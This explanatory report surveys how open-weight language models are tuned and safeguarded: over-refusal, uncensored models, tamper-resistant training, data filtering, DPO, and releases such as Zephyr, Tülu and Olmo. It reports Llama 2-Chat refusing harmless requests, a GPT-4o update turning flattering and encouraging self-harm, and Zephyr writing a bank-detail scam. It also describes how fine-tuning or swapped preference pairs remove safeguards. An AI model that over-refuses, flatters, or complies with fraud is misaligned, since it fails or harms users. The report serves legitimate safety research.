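Over-refusal is a good reason to change a model, since a games company could hardly use a chatbot that wouldn't discuss killing a character. Another is to improve how the model works in a particular language. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes among the benefits of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that closed developers might not give minority languages priority. These changes can also make a model safer. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data, so a model may need more safety training in those languages than its developer provided.

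People also disagree about what a good answer is. One example in the report by Bengio and colleagues is a user whose family is divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. A model can decline to discuss it, give the view of some average person, or adapt to the user, but it can't match everyone's preferences equally. Llama 2-Chat learned from annotators Meta selected partly because they agreed with its own team. A hospital or a religious charity in another country could reasonably want a model that learned from different annotators.

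In 2023, some developers released "uncensored" models, trained to refuse as little as possible. Eric Hartford, who published several, argued that mainstream models reflected American culture and politics, and that other groups deserved models of their own. He thought refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing fiction with evil characters, and that people should control the software on their own computers. He also argued that developers who want to build in a particular set of values need to start with a model that doesn't already have someone else's.

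The argument about starting points has some merit, since it is awkward to build one set of rules on top of another. But it assumes that somebody will add the new rules, and an uncensored model is already useful to a fraudster on the day of its release. Such a model also doesn't have the values of any neglected group, because it complies with whoever is using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have now tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

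The uncensored models of 2023 probably added little danger, because base models without refusals were already public and none of these models was very capable. This argument gets weaker as models improve. In most legitimate cases, a narrower change is enough, such as Meta's removal of Llama 2-Chat's system prompt.

### Training for tamper resistance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train a model that would stay safe even after someone else had retrained it. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then repeats these steps:

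1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material.
2. Measure how well the attack worked.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Train the model on harmless text at the same time, so that it stays useful.

The training looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

minimise λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

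- attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E[ ] is the average over many different attacks.
- L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe.
- L_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text has barely changed.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biological and cyber knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

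The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better, because the attacked model then spread its predictions over many possible next words and eventually did so throughout the simulated attacks.

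TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, and shows scores before tampering and the average after about 25 kinds of fine-tuning attack. The last column gives scores on MMLU questions about other subjects.

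| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU suppressed the knowledge well until someone retrained the model, while TAR kept most of it suppressed even after retraining. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which few companies would accept in a product.

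TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the defence was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that they had not simulated in training. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparisons because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

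### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering the pretraining data. If a model never learns something dangerous, removing its refusals cannot recover that knowledge. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the same architecture as Pythia. They used all the text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

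The full filter had two stages:

1. A program checked every document against a list of technical terms, which a Llama model had drawn from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of them.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided whether each was about the sensitive topics or just ordinary biology.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the more selective text used at the end.

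The researchers also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored about chance on the second version, and matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

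O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The protection from filtering was also less prone to accidental loss. Tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

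Ten thousand steps is still not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, are less sure this would be much of an obstacle.

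A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant paper's abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the papers could read them directly, so the model may not add much. This argument is weaker for novices, who may not know which papers to look for or how to apply them.

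Filtering the training data doesn't seem to make refusals last either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that specialist knowledge depends on precise facts from a few documents, while a model needs no such facts to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do little about the scams that worried the senators.

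The experiment also tested only small models without chat tuning, and only on multiple-choice questions. A filter for hacking knowledge would be difficult to design, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Adding documents with false biology did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### How the assessments of 2026 judge these defences

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful tuning burdensome enough. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering training data, at least for whole fields of science, but note that filtering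 the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They could not easily explain why results differ, because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed.

Bengio and colleagues take a similar view, describing filtering as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added later, but warning that it may also remove useful abilities. They say nobody knows how well any of these methods would work against real attackers, which they consider a key gap in the evidence. Developers could narrow this gap by attacking their own models before release, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

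Tse and colleagues, of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, argue that the largest models now need so much hardware and expertise to run and tune that the risk of tampering comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This favours open release, but only to a degree, because one group can tamper with a model and share the result with everyone else.

Kyle O'Brien wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had not seen much about filtering from the developers of open models. This is unfortunate because filtering is the most promising of these defences, and developers have to do it before the expensive part of training begins.

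### Protection that stays with the provider

Closed providers can supplement safety training by filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts and banning people. A filter may stop someone who gets past the model's refusals, and someone who keeps trying may lose access. These safeguards run on the provider's servers. A developer can publish a filter along with open weights, as Meta did for Llama 2, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about research on filtering training data, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is only plausible as a defence where people use the model through an interface that its developer monitors.

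A provider can also correct its mistakes. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it too flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

These extra safeguards are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Customers can also weaken a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning it through an API, though Toh and Jain note that the provider can detect this and withdraw access.

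A company that builds a product on open weights can add its own filters and monitoring, so its customers may be about as well protected as those of a closed provider. Open and closed models differ most when someone runs the model privately and wants harmful answers. Hosting sites can take down models that people have modified to give such answers. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but it does not stop someone who has already saved a copy.

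## OpenAssistant, Zephyr and Tülu: publishing the alignment data and method

Small groups also used open weights to do alignment training, and a few published all the data they tuned their models on. The volunteers behind OpenAssistant did this in April 2023, followed by Hugging Face with Zephyr in October and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with Tülu 2 in November. None of the three teams tested for safety as thoroughly as Meta had with Llama 2-Chat. But when one of their models behaved oddly, anyone could search the training data for the reason, which Röttger and colleagues couldn't do when they wanted to know why Llama 2-Chat refused harmless questions.

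### How volunteers built the OpenAssistant data

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant through a website that split the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening request, reply to one as the assistant, continue the conversation as the user, label a message for quality or rule-breaking, or rank several assistant replies to the same message. Because a message could have more than one reply, each conversation formed a tree.

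*OpenAssistant Conversations* describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Only 10,968 of its 66,497 conversation trees are complete, and 52,159 consist of a single opening request that nobody had yet answered. The team banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and it searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but it acknowledged that some of this text had probably slipped through.

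Under the project's later settings, three volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the team merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. This method counts how many volunteers preferred each reply to each of the others, accepts the most one-sided results first, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C.

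The team also published its instructions to volunteers, so outsiders can see how they were supposed to rank replies. Volunteers had to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings, and to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. If an OpenAssistant model hedges about medicine, outsiders can find the rule that probably caused it.

OpenAssistant's instructions on harmful requests are more surprising. The project told volunteers playing the assistant not to encourage violence or break the law, but it also told volunteers playing the user not to make requests that the assistant could only refuse. A model trained on the data therefore had few chances to learn a firm refusal. Meta, by contrast, paid its annotators to write such requests. The OpenAssistant team recommended its models for academic research only.

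The data also has an unusually clear record of whose judgement it contains. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active people contributed a large share of the messages. The contributors do not represent the general population, but researchers can take this into account because it is documented.

### OpenAssistant's RLHF model against its SFT model

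The team tuned Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon models on the conversations. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, it released one version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another that had also gone through RLHF. Higher scores are better on all four tests:

| Test | SFT version | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven standard language tasks | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Chat rating, with another language model as judge | 979 | 1068 |
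| OpenAI Evals, a mixed set of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval, a coding test | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The chat rating uses the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 89 points means winning about 63% of the time. So RLHF seems to have made the model better at conversation and worse at programming, with little effect otherwise. OpenAI had reported a much more consistent gain from the same method.

The OpenAssistant team suspected that its reward model was at fault. OpenAI's labellers had ranked answers written by the model being trained, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by people, so the reward model had to score a kind of text it had not been trained on. This explanation is plausible, since Meta kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2-Chat to avoid a milder form of the same problem. Anyone able to pay annotators could test it by collecting rankings of the SFT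 model's answers, training a new reward model on them and running the published code again.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

RLHF was difficult for a small team even with good data. The team had to train a reward model and then keep it in memory, along with the chat model and a frozen copy, while the chat model wrote new answers for it to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the new answers. (One of them was Christopher Manning, who had defended the release of LLaMA.)

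They started from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best possible model π* gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the price of moving away from π₀. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to calculate, so the formula isn't much use as it stands. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of Z(x) in four steps:

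1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).
2. Assume, as in training a reward model, that a person prefers answer y_c to answer y_r with probability σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ is the logistic function.
3. Substitute the first formula into the second. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it.
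4. Replace π* with the model in training, π, and adjust its weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

This gives a loss for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x) ) ] )

- y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one.
- Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio. It is zero if the model gives the answer the same probability as before training, positive if the answer has become likelier and negative if it has become less likely.

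At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the log-ratio later reaches +4 for the chosen answer, making it about 55 times more likely than at the start, and −6 for the rejected one, making it about 400 times less likely. The gap is 10, so with β = 0.1, σ(0.1 × 10) is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Training now gives this pair about half as much weight as it did at first, because the model already puts the two answers in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this automatic reduction in weight, the model could degenerate.

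The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −12 for the rejected one would also give 0.313, even though both answers have become less likely. If the rejected answer is a fraudulent letter and the chosen one is a refusal, DPO will make the letter less likely relative to the refusal, but some of the probability may go to a third answer that nobody compared.

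### Why DPO suited small teams

In practice, DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning. The program reads pairs of answers from a file, calculates how likely the model and its frozen copy are to write each one, and updates the model's weights. It doesn't require training a separate reward model first or generating answers from the chat model during training.

DPO also makes a release easier to document. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes during the run, so a complete record would have to include them all. With DPO, the file of pairs contains every answer the model learned from at that stage. Outsiders who have the file, the starting weights and the settings can repeat the training.

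They can also recover a version of the missing reward model. The first step of the derivation shows that β times an answer's log-ratio equals its reward, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. If a developer publishes the weights from before and after DPO, anyone can calculate whether the training favored a refusal over a helpful answer to a given question, and by how much.

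The same method can also make a model less safe. Someone who swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a public file can use the same program to train a model to prefer the rejected ones. This probably adds little danger, because people could already remove refusals cheaply, but a published set of safety comparisons saves them from writing examples.

### Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues had tried DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In October 2023 Hugging Face's team used it to turn the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model into a popular chatbot. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe a process with no human annotation at all:

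1. They tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that GPT-3.5 had written.
2. They took 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. Each came with answers from four different models, which GPT-4 had rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.
3. They treated the answer with the best average rating as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.
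4. They ran DPO on these pairs.

A typical Zephyr training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. At the rate Stanford had paid to train Alpaca, that would cost less than $300, whereas Meta had spent millions of dollars on its comparisons. Zephyr nevertheless scored 7.34 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The largest Llama 2-Chat, which is ten times its size, scored 6.86, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99.

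GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench answers, and it had also rated the answers Zephyr was trained on. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers that may be wrong, and models trained on its own output. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding than at other subjects. It also scored 61% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 70% for the largest Llama 2-Chat. Zephyr was probably pleasant to talk to for a model of its size, but the MT-Bench comparison with Llama 2-Chat makes it look better than it was.

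The team also tested which parts of the process mattered, using one pass through the data at each stage. AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as judge, compares models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

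DPO failed without SFT because the model had not learned the format of a conversation. After SFT, further training on the best answers alone made the model slightly worse, whereas DPO, which compares them with other answers, improved its MT-Bench score. Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO's gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as large, but the AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error. The final model was trained with DPO for three passes over the data and won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

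"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" states that the work aimed for helpfulness and did not consider whether the model would produce harmful output or illegal advice. When asked for a scam text message, the SFT version wrote one that told the victim about a $50,000 prize and requested bank details. The DPO version offered an iPhone instead and still requested bank details, but added a note, which a fraudster could simply delete, that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The paper suggests that adding adversarial prompts to the preference data would probably help, but says that safety data is harder to generate with other companies' models.

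### Tülu 2

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's recipe to all three sizes of Llama 2 to make Tülu 2. They first tuned the models on 326,154 examples from eleven sources, including 7,708 of the best-rated OpenAssistant conversations, 114,046 examples from ShareGPT, and 1,030 examples from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen set. LMSYS had never released its own ShareGPT data, so they used a version that someone else had compiled.

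The Tülu 2 team then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings and were surprised that it worked even at 70 billion parameters. The run took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips, which Google donated. That is little compute for a model of this size, but still more than most university groups could get without donated hardware.

DPO raised the largest model's AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1% and made its answers about 40% longer, which may have contributed to the higher score. It barely changed the results on factual knowledge, but the score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues pointed out that both sets of tuning data were mostly English. Because the data was published, anyone planning to use the model in Finnish or Swahili could have read it and guessed that the model might do worse in those languages.

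Ivison and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, using only prompts designed to produce hateful text, so their figures are higher than Meta's. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Toxic answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 77.3% |
| Llama 2 tuned on the first Tülu dataset | 39.9% |
| Llama 2 tuned on ShareGPT alone | 12.6% |
| Tülu 2, SFT only | 7.0% |
| Tülu 2 after DPO | 0.5% |
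| Llama 2-Chat | 0.0% |
| Zephyr | 64.0% |

Zephyr and the DPO version of Tülu 2 were trained on the same GPT-4 ratings with the same method, yet Zephyr wrote toxic text in most cases and Tülu 2 almost never did. The ratings therefore can't fully explain Zephyr's score. The two models also differed in their base model, Mistral for Zephyr and Llama 2 for Tülu 2, and in the conversations used for SFT. The SFT data clearly matters, because replacing the first Tülu dataset with the second cut the toxicity rate from 39.9% to 7.0% on the same base model. The second dataset relied more on text from OpenAI's models, so Tülu 2 may have copied some of their refusals, as earlier imitation models had.

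Someone could settle the question by tuning Mistral on Tülu's data and Llama 2 on Zephyr's, since the models and datasets are all public. Ivison and colleagues left the effect of DPO on refusals to future work, which they hoped their release would make possible. The release gave other researchers a common starting point. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 as its base for comparing DPO with reinforcement learning, and its benchmarks included ToxiGen and XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.

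### Tracing a behavior to the training data

Zephyr is a good small example of tracing. Tunstall and colleagues first tuned Mistral on all 1.47 million UltraChat conversations. The resulting model capitalised words wrongly and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

The Zephyr team found both the capitalisation errors and the unwanted disclaimers in the training data. They used a simple program to correct the capitalisation in about 5% of the data, filtered out the disclaimers, and kept the most helpful conversations. GPT-3.5 had written the dataset, so Zephyr had probably picked up GPT-3.5's habit of reminding people that it is a machine.

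A phrase found in the training data is a likely cause of a model's behavior, but confirming this requires retraining the model without it. The Zephyr team changed several things at once and did not report a version with only the disclaimers removed, so their explanation is not quite proven. An outsider could run that test in an afternoon, whereas nobody outside Meta could run a similar test to explain why Llama 2-Chat refuses to give a recipe for Christmas crack.

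Public training data can also help researchers spot misleading test results. Tunstall and colleagues reported that Zephyr scored 57% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, well above the 45% for the largest Llama 2-Chat. A month later, Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback, part of Zephyr's training data, contained prompts from TruthfulQA. They therefore left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving any model trained on UltraFeedback. They also noted that they couldn't rule out the same problem in OpenAI's models, because they had no way to check the training data.

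### Releases that cover every stage

Researchers could trace a behavior in Tülu 2 only as far back as the tuning data, because Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's pretraining data. Ai2 began to fill this gap in February 2024 by releasing its own base models. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release, which includes the full pretraining text, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints per model, and tools for looking up which text a model was trained on at each step.

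*Tulu 3* (November 2024) did something similar for the tuning stages. Ai2 published separate weights after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in sizes up to 405 billion parameters. It also released a reward model, the instruction datasets and a program for finding test questions in the training data. Outsiders could compare the same model before and after each stage, but they still could not inspect the pretraining data because the base model was Meta's Llama 3.1.

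*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, released in November 2025 with public data, code, checkpoints and training logs for every stage of training. The models include a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data".

Ettinger and colleagues give a good reason for publishing the pretraining data along with the tuning data. Researchers had found that rewarding a model for something unrelated to correctness could raise its test scores as much as rewarding correct answers. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, so almost any further training brought out the answers. Researchers can't check this if the base model's data is secret. Ai2 therefore released versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement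 learning directly from the base model, and removed any overlap with the earlier training text from the reinforcement-learning data.

Training the first 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The team spent about nine of those days on tuning, partly because it had to repeat stages with different settings. An improved version, Olmo 3.1, matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size on many mathematics tests but trailed it by about ten points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. By the end of 2025, fully documented models therefore performed close to other open models of their size, though well below the strongest models of any kind.

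Ai2 has continued this work with smaller models. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints and code, so that researchers with modest hardware can study how models learn. A day later, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a 4-billion-parameter research agent that searches for sources to answer questions. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments and published the model, code and data. These releases are useful for controlled experiments, but a finding about refusals in a small model may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

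### Why open human preference data is scarce

Most of these projects got their preference data from other models. Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Olmo 3, writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Taken literally, this overlooks OpenAssistant, which published its rankings, instructions, software and models. The statement is more accurate if it refers to people's comparisons of a model's own answers, which RLHF normally requires and OpenAssistant did not collect. Lambert describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models.

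Cost is the obvious reason for the shortage. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000. He says the data arrives in batches over several weeks, and he expects buyers to discard much of the early batches. Data companies also give priority to large or famous customers. A team that can tune a model for a few hundred dollars using GPT-4's ratings would find it hard to justify buying human comparisons.

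This explains why few groups collect the data, but not why those that do keep it private, since putting a finished dataset online costs almost nothing. One reason is that standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. A company of Meta's size could presumably negotiate, while a new customer probably couldn't. Competition is another likely reason, but a weaker one than it seems, because Lambert explains that comparisons work best for training the model whose answers people compared, or a close relative. A rival would therefore get less from Meta's data than Meta did, whereas the data would be exactly what someone studying Llama 2-Chat's refusals needs.

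Privacy is a good reason to withhold some kinds of preference data. Chatbots often ask users to choose between two answers or give a thumbs up, and their conversations may include medical problems or family arguments. People who click a button haven't agreed to let strangers read the conversation. Removing names wouldn't always be enough, because the details of a story can identify the person telling it.

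The same argument is much less convincing for comparisons that a developer commissions. OpenAssistant told its volunteers that the dataset would be public, asked them to flag personal information and had moderators review what they flagged. A developer could do the same with paid annotators, who mostly write prompts as instructed and have little need to mention their own lives. It could also publish only a sample. If Meta really paid about $8 million for 1.4 million comparisons, 10,000 safety comparisons would have cost it less than $60,000 at that rate. That sample would be too small to train a rival to Llama 2-Chat, but probably large enough to show which harmless requests Meta's annotators had preferred to see refused.

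## What outsiders could check in GPT-4 and in Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta released both the base and the chat weights of Llama 2, so outsiders could test what tuning had changed by comparing the two models, even without Meta's preference data. Meta withheld the versions in between. OpenAI offered the public only the finished GPT-4, so outsiders who wanted to know what RLHF had changed had to rely on the comparisons OpenAI published.

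### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained to predict text using public and licensed data, then tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Safety is a fair reason to withhold details that would help others build a similar model sooner, but a poor one to withhold details such as the number of human comparisons used for RLHF, which Meta published for Llama 2 four months later.

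OpenAI said more about how it trained GPT-4 to refuse. It supplemented human feedback with automatic graders called rule-based reward models. For these, OpenAI prompted GPT-4 itself with a request, an answer and a set of written rules, and had it classify the answer as, for example, a well-phrased refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. During RLHF, OpenAI used these classifications to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one advised against smoking and then suggested some places to look. Other developers could copy this method, but they couldn't test OpenAI's graders.

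OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3.5 had a different base model and had also gone through RLHF.

A few other results compare the tuned GPT-4 with its base model, which is closer to what an auditor would want. OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Some individual scores changed much more. The microeconomics score fell from 90% to 76.7%, but that exam had only 30 questions, so the difference was four answers. OpenAI reasonably concluded that RLHF had not much changed what the model could do on exams like these. It did not make the same comparison for essays, because a base model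 is bad at following instructions.

RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, but OpenAI said in a footnote that it had not checked whether its tuning data contained questions from the test. Researchers later found TruthfulQA questions in the public data used to tune Zephyr, but nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-4's tuning data for them.

### GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning

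OpenAI also compared how well the two versions judged their own uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives an 80% probability turn out to be right about 80% of the time. OpenAI used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, took the probability that each version assigned to each of the letters A to D, and sorted these predictions into groups by confidence. The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error:

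error = Σ ( n_b / N ) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

- b is a group of predictions with similar confidence, and Σ adds up the results for all the groups.
- n_b is the number of predictions in the group, and N is the total number.
- accuracy_b is the share of the group's predictions that were right.
- confidence_b is the average probability the model gave them.

On OpenAI's charts, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy is 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the tuned one.

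*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be well calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better just by lowering its confidence on those questions, and pretraining should remove errors this easy to fix.

RLHF doesn't push a model towards good calibration unless the reward model penalises misplaced confidence. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose the base model gives answer B a probability of 60% and answer C 40%, and that B is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores B one point higher and β is 0.5, B's probability rises to about 92%. The model still picks B, so its exam result is the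 same, but it now gives 92% to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Something like this may be why GPT-4's exam average stayed level while its calibration got worse.

Outsiders could repeat the half of OpenAI's test that measured the finished model's calibration, but measuring how tuning changed it also required the base model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) measured the calibration of several finished chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the largest Llama 2-Chat. It also found that asking GPT-4 to state its confidence in words was a partial remedy, because those statements were much better calibrated than its underlying probabilities. OpenAI's result doesn't show which stage of tuning worsened calibration, because it compares the model before any tuning with the model after all of it.

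Researchers with open models could measure the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF separately, and their results were mixed. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning on the Alpaca data significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started directly from LLaMA, but worsened it when it started from an instruction-tuned version. Some of the calibration loss that seemed to come from RLHF in GPT-4's chart may therefore have come from supervised instruction tuning.

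Later work supports OpenAI's general finding. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They had each model answer a question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models tuned with reinforcement learning were not. Asking a base model to reason step by step also made its calibration worse, so tuning is not the only cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists the problem as unsolved. It describes the chat format as one cause, since tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

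None of these studies confirms the figure for GPT-4. They suggest that it is believable and that its size depends on training details OpenAI has not published.

### Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat token by token

In December 2023 Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, reported a more detailed comparison for Llama 2. They worked at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and needed nothing from Meta beyond the weights it had released. Their method was simple:

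1. Give the chat model a question and record its answer, taking the likeliest token at every step.
2. At each position in the answer, show the base model the question and everything the chat model has written so far.
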